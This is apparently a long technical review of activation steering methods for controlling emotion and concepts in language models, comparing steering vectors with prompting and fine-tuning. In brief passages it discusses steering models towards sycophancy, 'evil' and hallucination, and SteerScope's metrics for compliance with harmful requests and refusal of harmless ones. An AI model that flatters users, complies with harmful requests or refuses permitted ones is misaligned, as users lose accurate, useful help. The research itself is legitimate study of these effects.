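A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction. Mack and Turner also used the same objective to train small LoRA adapters on the weights that turn one layer's neuron activations into its output, so the push depends on what the layer is computing at each token. One adapter consistently made Qwen-1.8B do its arithmetic in Portuguese, but the mistakes it introduced changed with the numbers in the problem. Mack and Turner had the impression that adapters carried over to new prompts less well than vectors did.

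A later project dropped the target layer and worked on the model's output instead. It trained 20 separate sets of adapters on Qwen1.5-14B, each with one adapter per layer, and rewarded next-token probabilities that differed from the original model's. With that reward alone, the model spread its probability over too many tokens and produced gibberish, so the training also rewarded confident predictions. Each run used 384 prompts, such as a drunken conversation between friends at three in the morning, chosen to draw out candid talk instead of the usual assistant manner.

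The experimenter turned each adapter into a steering vector by averaging the difference between the adapted and original models' activations. An AI judge then described how each adapter and each vector changed the model's answers to 96 new prompts. For five of the 20 vectors, the description closely matched the adapter's. Three of these were clean controls, one each for asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. A fourth seemed to add a third character to the conversation, but subtracting it made the model write alliterative verse. The fifth made the model mention being an AI more often.

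The figure of five depends partly on the threshold the experimenter chose, because all 20 match scores lay between about 0.71 and 0.86. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector failed to reproduce the rudeness despite scoring 0.80. Apparently, no single direction could produce this behaviour.

*Gradient Atoms* (2026) also looks for low-rank changes without labels, but gets them from training data rather than perturbations. The method starts with a copy of Gemma-3 4B fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. For each pair, it computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights so that the model fits that pair better. It then decomposes the 5,000 gradients into 500 recurring components, any of which an engineer can add to the weights or subtract from them. This requires the fine-tuning data, whereas the perturbation search needs only the model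 and a prompt.

### A cheaper search

Gradient ascent has to run the model many times for each vector. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, replace it with a calculation based on the Jacobian, J. This is the matrix of rates at which each number in the target-layer state changes as each number in the source-layer state changes. For a very small push v, the change at the target layer is:

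h′ − h ≈ Jv

The best vector v of length 1 is therefore the one that makes Jv longest. If J triples the length of a push along one direction and halves the length of a push along a perpendicular direction, the method returns the first direction. Finding several such vectors takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, so it is practical to try every pair in a model.

Ayyub and Strand compared their vectors with those from the original search on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. The two kinds performed about equally when measured by the model's next-token scores, but those from the original search did modestly better when a judge read full answers. Both steered more strongly than a vector built from contrasting examples and transferred better between question sets.

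The selection procedure may account for some of that lead. In a version of the comparison with two question sets, the experimenter computed 12 vectors per search method and kept the one with the largest and steadiest effect on the test questions, but did not choose the contrast vector from a similar pool. At high strengths, the searched vectors also often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the contrast vector never did.

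### Whether a large effect marks a useful direction

The argument for all these methods is that a direction with an unusually large effect must matter to the model. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, give a reason to doubt that such a direction will also be a good control. They measured how sharply the probability of a chosen first word responds to changes in the steering vector, and found the 15 directions in which the probability changes most abruptly. Then they took an ordinary steering vector, built from 20 contrasting pairs, and steered with only the part along those directions.

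In all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, this moved more than half of the inputs the wrong way. Azizi and colleagues think such directions are sensitive because later layers amplify them strongly, and that the amplification varies between inputs. Removing this part of the vector, typically 1 to 5% of its squared length, improved the model's longer answers in all 25 conditions they tested.

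The rate of wrong moves ranged from 53% to 100%. Since 53% is little worse than chance, "reversed" is too strong a word for some of the 36. Also, the measure covers tiny changes and a single output word, whereas Mack and Turner's search applies a substantial push and measures the change in whole hidden states. Still, their objective doesn't reward a consistent effect, since they usually train the vector on one prompt. They suggested training on more prompts and favouring vectors that change the later activations similarly on all of them.

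Perpendicular vectors can also produce the same behaviour, so an engineer with 100 of them can't assume that they represent 100 behaviours. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post from July 2024, starts with a vector, found by search, that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. The experimenter then looked for perpendicular vectors that would reproduce its effect at the target layer, and more than 800 of them made the model write code. They had to be much longer than the original, and the effect vanished when the experimenter shortened some of them to its length. Averaging the first 20 also gave the model's normal answer. But such substitutes are not always available. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), the researchers trained two vectors perpendicular to one that improved a model's reasoning, and neither matched it.

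A commenter on the original post raised a deeper problem. The search may push the hidden state to places that no real input would reach, and so show what the model can be made to do rather than what it does. The planted behaviours are the best evidence against this, because the model had actually learned them. The Jacobian method also provides some evidence against it. A vector that raised a small model's arithmetic accuracy from 6% to 90% was already 3.7 times as present as a random direction in the model's activations on arithmetic problems. On word problems unrelated to mathematics, it was less present than a random direction.

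### Searching for an emotion

The search can't target a particular emotion, which is a drawback for emotion control. An engineer who wants a sadder voice would have to train a batch of vectors and read or listen to the output of each one, with no guarantee that any of them produces sadness. Mack's faster algorithm learns 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters, so most of the work is in checking the outputs. The search may also save little labelling. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that a vector trained towards a chosen behaviour on one example can work on many other inputs. If that holds for emotion, an engineer who uses the search only has to write one example fewer.

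The choice of prompts gives some control over which vectors the search finds. Mack reports that with at least ten prompts, the search tends to return vectors for the most salient concept in the set. An engineer could run it on a dozen mournful messages, but their most salient concept might be bereavement, or the way chatbots respond to it.

Something similar happened in the Llama-3.2-1B replication, whose prompt had nothing to do with feelings. Two of the 128 vectors put the model into what looked like a crisis-support mode. When asked for a haiku about flowers, it replied "I'm here to listen", and when asked for the nearest airport, it gave the number of a crisis line. These vectors would be useless for controlling sadness or sympathy, but finding them is informative because someone working from a list of standard emotions would be unlikely to look for this mode, and a vector meant to make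 a model sound caring could trigger the same canned replies.

The Jacobian method gave weaker results on creative prompts, where it mostly changed the style of the text and left the content alone. When the prompt asked for a lighthouse keeper's letter to his estranged daughter, it usually changed the tone, wording or layout. These results are still of some interest because an emotion control has to change tone, although the shifts were unlabelled and nobody had asked for them. The search is probably best used as Mack and Turner suggest, by running it on a few prompts to see what can be steered in a model and then collecting contrasting examples for the behaviours worth controlling.

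## The case for emotion directions built from a small contrast set

To steer emotion, many researchers skip the search that Mack and Turner recommend and collect contrasting examples instead. They run the model on some sad texts and some neutral ones and use the difference between the average activations as the steering vector. In their view, avoiding labels saves little work because the examples are easy to collect. They also consider label-free methods less precise, because these return hundreds of features or vectors and someone still has to find out which of them, if any, produces sadness.

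According to *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), almost all steering methods rely on contrasting examples, which are easy to make. For example, an engineer can pick a similar answer from a pool of candidates as the negative example. The paper describes this reliance as a limitation to be reduced in future work. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adds that steering with SAEs has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings. Du and colleagues' text-to-speech results at ordinary steering strengths fit that claim, but it does not hold in general, since Liu, Wang and Zou's best SAE method clearly beat a contrast vector on Llama-2-7B.

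### How many pairs a direction needs

The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, extends Turner and colleagues' single pair of prompts to many pairs. With n pairs, where h⁺ is the activation for the example that shows the behaviour and h⁻ the activation for the one that doesn't, the vector is:

v = [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)] / n

Each difference contains a part that all the pairs share, ideally the behaviour, and a part specific to that pair, such as its topic or wording. Averaging keeps the shared part and shrinks the specific parts. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, their average over 100 pairs is about a tenth as long as a typical one.

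*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly a steering vector's direction settles as pairs are added, using 36 datasets. It compared a reference vector built from 500 pairs with vectors built from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. On most datasets, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found a similar limit in the effect on the model. Vectors from 160 examples steered almost exactly as well as vectors from a set five times larger.

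A vector with a stable direction can still steer poorly. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors for a "vegan" persona built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. So 100 pairs may be enough to fix a vector's direction but not enough for strong steering. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* also warns that a vector is likely to work only on inputs similar to those used to build it.

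### How EmoVec builds its directions

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how little human work the examples can require. Its method, EmoVec, was applied to eight emotions. A language model expanded short descriptions of social situations into full scenarios, each ending in a question. In one, a partner has spent much of the couple's emergency fund without asking, and the question is how "you" feel inside. The team filtered the scenarios by hand and kept 160 per emotion, half for building vectors and half for testing. The model to be steered then answered each scenario twice, once in a flat, factual style and once while vividly expressing the emotion. A scoring model rated the answers, and the team dropped pairs with low ratings. People had to name the emotions, write the prompts and check the scenarios, but did not have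 to write or label any answers.

For each scenario t, the method averages the hidden states over each answer and subtracts:

Δₜ = hₜ(emotional) − hₜ(neutral)

Averaging these shifts would give an ordinary contrast vector. Yong and colleagues suspect that the shifts also carry content from the scenarios, such as money or family, so they clean them in two stages. The first subtracts Δ̄, the average shift for that emotion:

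Δ′ₜ = Δₜ − Δ̄

The second pools the centred shifts for all eight emotions, finds the few directions along which they vary most, and removes them. With those directions as the columns of U, the step is:

Δ̂ₜ = Δ′ₜ − UUᵀΔ′ₜ

The steering vector v is then the direction of length 1 along which the cleaned shifts for one emotion vary most.

As printed, the first stage subtracts Δ̄, which is the ordinary contrast vector, and so removes the emotion direction the method is meant to find. Suppose the first number in each shift measures anger and the second measures whether the argument is about money or work. If two scenarios give shifts of (5, 1) and (5, −1), their average is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only in topic. The second stage can only remove more. The paper describes what remains after this subtraction as noise from the particular scenarios. The equations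 also don't determine the sign of v, since v and −v fit the cleaned shifts equally well, and one of them would presumably make the model less angry.

The results suggest that the experiments used something other than the printed equations. Emotion scores rose with steering strength for most emotions, and a plot of the cleaned shifts shows a separate cluster for each emotion. If the team had subtracted each emotion's own average, all the clusters would have nearly the same centre. A plausible correction is to subtract the average over all eight emotions, which would remove what emotional answers share and keep what is particular to anger. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts texts of one emotion with texts of all the others. Yong and colleagues have released their code, which should show what the experiments computed.

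### What steering at the last layer does

EmoVec adds αv to the hidden state after the last layer, at every token. From there the model only rescales the state and compares it with a vector u for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving out the rescaling, the score of a token is:

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The second term is the same whatever the text is about, so steering at this point gives some words a fixed bonus and others a fixed penalty. This matches the team's example, in which a steered answer to a bored, tired user contains more words like "exhausting" and "empty". Each such word becomes part of the context for the words that follow, so the tone of the whole answer can change.

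The team chose this layer because classifiers separated emotional states best there. However, the classifiers described in the appendix distinguished posts by depressed users from other posts, not eight emotions from each other. Arad and colleagues' work on SAE features also gives reason to doubt that the best place to read a concept is the best place to steer it. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* steers the middle third of the layers instead.

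GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged how strongly each answer to the test scenarios expressed the target emotion, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over the eight emotions were:

| Steering strength | Emotion score | Similarity to unsteered answer (embedding model) | Similarity to unsteered answer (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
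| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

The two other models gained about as much at a strength of 50. Not every emotion followed the average, and some scores did not rise steadily with strength. Llama-3.1-8B's disgust score went from 51 to 62, back to 54 and then to 63 as the strength rose, and the largest model's trust score stayed at about 77. The similarity columns probably exaggerate how much light steering changes the answers. The model samples its answers at random, so two unsteered answers to the same question would also differ. The first row leaves out this variation because it compares the unsteered answers with themselves.

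The main weakness is the choice of baseline. Both main tables compare EmoVec only with the unsteered model, and not with a prompted or fine-tuned model, a random vector or a plain contrast vector, so they can't show that the two cleaning stages help. According to the abstract, ablation studies confirm that they do, but the paper reports none. Prompting would have been an easy comparison to add, since the vectors come from answers the model wrote when prompted to be emotional.

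A further experiment used 500 mental-health counselling questions and a small trained network that sets the emotion and steering strength for each question. GPT-4o rated Qwen2.5-7B's emotional richness at 78.8 with steering, up from 66.1 and level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen's professionalism rating barely changed. But the larger models received the same prompts without steering, so this comparison doesn't show how they would do if a user asked for more warmth.

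Researchers have used similar methods in speech synthesis. *EmoShift* (2026) describes EmoSteer-TTS, a system from about the same time that takes its directions from a few neutral and emotional examples. EmoShift itself learns its directions by training.

### What readers notice

An automatic judge may reward things that readers don't notice. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, showed steered text to people. Each of their vectors is also a difference of averages, the average activation for one emotion minus the mean of the averages for the others. They computed the vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels, far more than a small contrast set. The number of comments per emotion was very uneven, with 19,440 for joy, 881 for disgust and 814 for fear.

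The team steered a variant of Llama-3-8B at every layer towards each of six emotions, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. These strengths aren't comparable with EmoVec's, which multiply a vector of length 1 at a single layer. Each of 190 participants read the 48 resulting answers to one of 19 prompts, such as a request to comment on a customer's review. They rated each answer from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on how easy it was to understand. The team had already excluded 37 people who did badly on a test of recognising emotion in text or rushed through the survey.

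The last three columns of the table give effect sizes as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It measures the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after removing what the other factors explain.

| Emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at 0.35 | Effect of the target emotion | Effect of strength | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
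| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The abstract gives the effect of the target emotion, which is 0.616 for disgust and 0.042 for surprise. The disgust figure shows that readers found more disgust in texts steered towards disgust than in texts steered towards something else, but not that stronger steering produced more of it. The effect of strength is closer to measuring that, but it averages over all six targets, five of which are the wrong emotion. The interaction between target and strength is the best measure of the three, because it is large only if increasing the strength affects the target emotion differently from the others. By that measure, steering still worked best for disgust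 and hardly worked at all for surprise.

Diallo and colleagues recommend strengths of about 0.15. Above 0.15 to 0.2, the texts were harder to understand and, for most emotions, less varied in vocabulary. Strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on the ratings of any emotion. The gains at 0.35 in the table therefore came with worse writing. Steering towards anger also made readers see more disgust and sadness, so the emotion controls were not entirely separate.

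The study gives some support for using small sets, because the two emotions with the fewest examples, disgust and fear, rose the most, while steering toward surprise failed with almost 6,000 examples. But the study used only one model, which the team chose because it had responded best to style vectors in early tests, and did not compare steering with prompting.

### Whether the directions hold across languages

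If a model represents sadness similarly in every kind of text, a few examples in one language might be enough to find a direction for it that works in all of them. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for such a shared representation in three families of models. They took neutral sentences that a model had rewritten in several emotions, averaged the hidden states for each sentence, and extracted the main directions along which the averages varied. The first direction ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. They compared the space defined by these directions with hidden states for eight datasets of human writing, including English tweets, German plays and Hindi stories. The average direction for an emotion in the rewritten sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 with its counterpart in the human writing.

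The representation of emotion was also spread widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, about three-quarters of the neurons in each layer separated a typical basic emotion from the others with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen example of something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that a direction, which draws on the whole hidden state, is a more natural control than a handful of neurons.

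Their steering method, however, is not a fixed direction. It computes an update from the current hidden state:

h′ = h + U f(Uᵀh)

Here U holds the 40 main directions of the emotion space, and f is a small network trained separately for each target emotion. The training rewarded the model for naming the target emotion when asked which emotion a text expressed, and penalised large changes to the final hidden state. This is supervised training, much closer to training the small adapters used in fine-tuning than to averaging over 100 pairs.

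The accuracy they report is the percentage of texts for which the model gave the target emotion as its answer. Before steering it was between 5% and 11% in every language, about what one would expect with nine emotions to choose from. After steering it was:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo 2 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 91% | 91% |
| French | 92% | 97% | 94% |
| German | 86% | 92% | 91% |
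| Spanish | 89% | 85% | 81% |
| Italian | 88% | 88% | 81% |
| Hindi | 67% | 66% | 46% |

Steering was weakest in Hindi, where some emotions did not respond at all. Steering Ministral towards "happy" lowered the rate from 14% to 10%. Reichman and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of Hindi in the models' training data.

"Accuracy" is an odd name for this measure, because at 90% the model gives the same answer about almost every text, whatever emotion the text expresses. The score measures how completely the module overrides the model's judgement. It is good evidence of control over what the model reports, but weak evidence about whether the model can write sadly in Italian. For writing, the paper gives a few examples. In one, steering towards fear changed the opening of "Je savais que je prenais des risques" ("I knew that I was taking risks") to "Je crains" ("I fear"), substituting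 an emotion word and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Emotion words or emotional meaning

That example illustrates the main objection to these directions, which is that they may track emotion words instead of emotional meaning. The objection applies especially to EmoVec, because the prompt for its emotional answers asks for "emotion words", the scoring guidelines reward them, and steering at the last layer gives certain words a fixed bonus. Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies of emotion neurons and emotion circuits have the same problem, because they all used texts with explicit emotion vocabulary.

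To test this, Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion only through events and behaviour. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn beside a photograph. Each of eight emotions appears in three different subject areas, so that a classifier can't succeed just by recognising a topic such as death. To compare the vignettes with 80 texts full of emotion words, Keeman ran both sets through six versions of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and trained simple classifiers on the hidden states.

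A classifier separating emotional vignettes from neutral ones reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model, within the first 9 to 38% of the layers. It classified none of 24 detailed but unemotional stories as emotional, so it wasn't merely detecting vivid writing. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, and without emotion words the AUROC for that task fell by 5 to 7 points in the smallest models and by 1 to 2 points in the larger ones. The models therefore represent more than keywords, although keywords help them identify the specific emotion. *Negative Before Positive* reaches a similar conclusion about good and bad news, since reversing the outcome while keeping the topic fixed reversed the sign of the model's response.

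Classifiers trained on texts with emotion words scored between 0.81 and 0.94 on the vignettes, while classifiers trained on the vignettes scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on those texts. Scores depended on which texts were used for training in all six models, most of all in the smallest. This suggests that a steering direction built from a contrast set of emotion words depends partly on the words themselves. In four of the six models, hidden states also grouped more by whether the text contained emotion words than by which emotion it expressed.

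Keeman also copied activations from the texts with emotion words into the model while it read a vignette. Copying from a different emotion succeeded in all 17 pairs, more often than copying from the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the copied activations carry a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion itself. However, the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied text, so a 100% rate would mean that the specific emotion did transfer. The conclusion holds only if success means reading the vignette correctly, so this experiment is hard to use as evidence either way.

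One person wrote the vignettes, and no independent panel checked that readers see the intended emotions in them. More importantly for steering, these tests all measure what a model represents when it reads, and Keeman did not steer its writing. A direct test would build one vector from answers in which the speaker names their anger and another from answers in which the speaker shows it through actions, then ask readers to rate the text steered with each, as Diallo and colleagues did. EmoVec's scenarios already avoid naming the target emotion, so only the prompt for the answers would need to change.

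## The case for prompting or fine-tuning instead

EmoVec builds its vectors from answers that a model wrote when prompted to express an emotion vividly. An engineer could use that prompt directly instead of building the vectors. Developers train chat models at length to follow written instructions, so a prompt uses an ability the model already has. Prompting works through any service that accepts text, and it doesn't require picking a layer, finding a unit or setting a strength. A prompt can also include conditions, such as "sound sad, but get the dates right", that a single direction has no obvious way to express.

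Fine-tuning has the advantage of feedback. Each training step compares the model's predictions with the desired answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap, so training works against changes that spoil the output. A mean-difference vector is computed from the model's activations as it reads contrasting examples, and nothing in that calculation checks what the model will write once an engineer adds the vector. Fine-tuning can also act on many layers at once, and it takes up no room in the user's request.

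If both arguments are right, prompting and fine-tuning should beat vectors built from averages, and vectors trained on outputs should come somewhere in between.

### Five hundred concepts

That is roughly what Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found. They drew 500 concepts for each test from the published descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024, and tried to make the models work each concept into their answers. For every concept they had 72 example answers that contained it, written by GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model), and 72 ordinary answers. The test used ten general instructions per concept. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (R) and for fluency (F), and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

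score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with C = 2, R = 1 and F = 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the same answer ignored the instruction altogether, so that R = 0, it would get 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the concept regardless of the question, or by leaving a fluent answer untouched.

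For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote one instruction per concept, which went before the user's request. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 strengths for each concept on half of the requests and scored it on the other half. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune, so this procedure, if anything, favoured steering.

| Method | Average | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
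|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
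| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting doesn't act on a layer, but it has two scores per model because each layer came with its own list of concepts. Full fine-tuning took too much compute to run on more than 20 concepts and one model, so its average is not strictly comparable with the others.

The best result that Wu and colleagues list under fine-tuning comes from LoReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning. LoReFT changes the hidden state, so it is a steering method trained on outputs. The last row of the table weakens the feedback argument, because the supervised steering vector was also trained to make the example answers more probable and still had almost no effect. ReFT-r1, which learns both to detect the concept and to steer towards it, did far better with a single direction. Feedback on outputs therefore seems to help, but it isn't enough.

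The mean-difference vector was among the best methods at detecting a concept in a text, with an average AUROC of 0.942 against 0.929 for asking a language model and 0.695 for the SAE feature. But it scored 0.239 at steering. Arad and colleagues likewise found that SAE features that detect a concept well often steer poorly, and their better choice of features narrowed the SAE's gap without closing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions of SAE features tend to be about particular words and miss broader ideas, so the labels partly explain the SAE's poor results.

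### Broad goals and exact words

The same lean towards particular words may have hurt the other vectors too. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompting and steering on goals at three levels of detail. At the first level the model should, for example, express autonomy. At the second it should do so by describing decisions as its own choice, and at the third it has to use the word "self-authored". The scores again combine concept, instruction and fluency in a harmonic mean, this time from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, averaged over goals about personality, sentiment and language features, they were:

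| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferred and rejected answers) | 2.94 | 2.72 | 1.72 |
| Mean-difference vector | 2.76 | 2.85 | 0.07 |

For a broad goal, a trained vector worked as well as a prompt, and even the plain mean difference came close. For exact wording, the mean difference failed completely. One likely reason is that when two 100-token answers differ in one word, that word supplies only about a hundredth of each average, and the difference between the averages mostly reflects something else. Adding a vector at every token is also poorly suited to putting one word in one place.

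Prompting was also stable across the three levels on Qwen-2.5-7B, but on Llama-3.1-8B, prompting without examples dipped when the goal was an exact language feature. Adding a few examples usually improved prompting on the broader goals, but the gains then levelled off. For exact wording, further examples helped less and sometimes made results worse.

Xu and colleagues think this pattern helps explain why prompting does so well on AxBench. It also means AxBench may understate what steering can do with a broad goal like sadness.

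### Steering that imitates a prompt

Another reply in defense of steering is to learn from what prompts do. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that a prompt also changes the activations of every later token, so it can be treated as steering that the model carries out itself. To measure this effect, Heyman and Vandeputte have the model answer a question under an instruction such as "agree with everything the user says". They then run the finished answer through the model twice, once after the instructed prompt and once after the plain question. Subtracting the second set of hidden states from the first gives the change that the instruction caused at each token.

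That push turned out to be very uneven. On answers steered towards sycophancy it was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have gone either way, and close to nothing at many other tokens. A constant steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the hidden state:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

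Training sets v, w and b, and the engineer can still set the overall strength, α. If w · h + b is 3 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a phrase, then with α = 1 the first token moves by 3v and the second doesn't move.

They trained these parameters either to make the steered hidden states match the prompted ones or to maximize the probability of the desired answer. Their strongest version, A-PSR, applies the operation at every layer and trains all layers together. On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, A-PSR trained to match hidden states scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter model, against 1.075. The gain came from the concept score, and on the smaller model relevance dropped noticeably.

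A-PSR can outperform the prompting it imitates because it learns only from successes. On AxBench, a stronger language model wrote the example answers. In a second test, on the traits "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", Heyman and Vandeputte threw out prompted answers that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. They compared methods at the steering strength that made the text as coherent as prompted text. On Qwen2.5-7B, A-PSR had a trait score of 83.9 out of 100, compared with 71.6 for prompting. On two Llama models it led by only about one point. A plain mean-difference vector at one layer scored between 29 and 35 on all three models.

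The uneven strength may account for less of this than the paper suggests. With steering at a single layer, letting the strength vary raised the trait score by 9 to 25 points over a constant vector trained the same way. With steering at every layer, the advantage mostly vanished, and on Llama-3.2-3B the constant vectors did better (95.8 against 92.5). This may be because, as Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest, later layers partly redistribute the effect of a constant push to the tokens where a prompt would have put it. Training against prompted activations in all layers may matter more than the formula for λ.

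The method is also far from label-free. Someone has to name the concept, write a prompt that works, and supply a judge to discard the failures, so it suits people who already have a good prompt and want to adjust the strength of its effect.

Steering does not always beat prompting. On a test of formatting instructions, such as writing in lower case or adding a title, Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of instructions with the best steering method and 85.7% with prompting. Engineers with access to a model's activations can use both, which worked better than either alone, though coherence usually fell a little. Prompting plus a single-layer version of the steering method reached 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B and 89.8% on Phi-3-mini, where prompting alone reached 72.5%.

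### A wider count of side effects

Steering might damage more than relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published SteerScope in October 2026, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, to measure more of the possible damage. They ran 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, using AxBench's 500 concepts and the same kind of judge. Eight methods, including mean differences and SAE features, calculate a direction or similar edit without training it on outputs. Nine, including A-PSR, LoReFT and ReFT-r1, learn their intervention directly. Two use a separate network that turns a written description into an intervention. The other four are baselines: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

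One of the 15 metrics measures how clearly the answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure whether the effect holds in other languages, how much training data the method needs, and how much the effect depends on which training examples are used.

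To combine the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of the metric's range and take the plain average:

side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

The combined side effect is the average loss across eleven metrics, each measured as a fraction of its range, so it can be small even when one ability suffers a serious loss. For example, if relevance falls by 0.2 on its scale of 0 to 2, mathematics accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, and nothing else changes, each loss is 0.1 and the combined figure is 0.2 / 11, or about 0.018. At the strength that gave its best overall score, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points on Gemma-2-9B and had a combined side effect of 0.12, which is an average loss of 12% of each metric's range.

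Yang and colleagues found that no activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing larger combined side effects. That comparison counted all eleven metrics equally, so they repeated it with a million random weightings. In 99.8% of the draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no other method at any tested strength beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When the weightings put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, these figures fell to 89% and 92%.

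For these models, this result rules out a steering method that is better than a good prompt in every respect, but it doesn't show that prompting is best. A-PSR expresses concepts more strongly than the prompt, so a user who cares mostly about the concept might reasonably prefer it. In SteerScope's runs, A-PSR also beat the prompt on AxBench's own harmonic mean.

Steering also has an advantage that these comparisons partly hide. An engineer can adjust the steering strength α continuously, which isn't possible with a prompt. Yang and colleagues regard this as the main reason to keep using steering. But for most methods, raising α strengthened both the concept and the side effects.

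Changing a prompt's wording can also adjust how strongly a concept is expressed, but only coarsely. For SteerScope's main prompts, a language model wrote a separate instruction for each concept. SteerScope also tested one fixed sentence that told the model to bring in the concept even if the result made no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, the tailored prompts raised concept expression by 1.08 points and lowered relevance by 0.04. The fixed prompt raised concept expression by 1.45 points, more than A-PSR did, and lowered relevance by 0.51. These two settings are too far apart for fine adjustment. The experimenters tested LoRA at only one strength, but an engineer can vary it by multiplying LoRA's add-on by any number before adding it to the weights.

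### Other languages and small training sets

All the training examples were for English use, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the effects held when they gave the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The table gives changes from the unsteered model on scales of 0 to 2. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the other four languages.

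| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | | |
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.80 / 0.74 |
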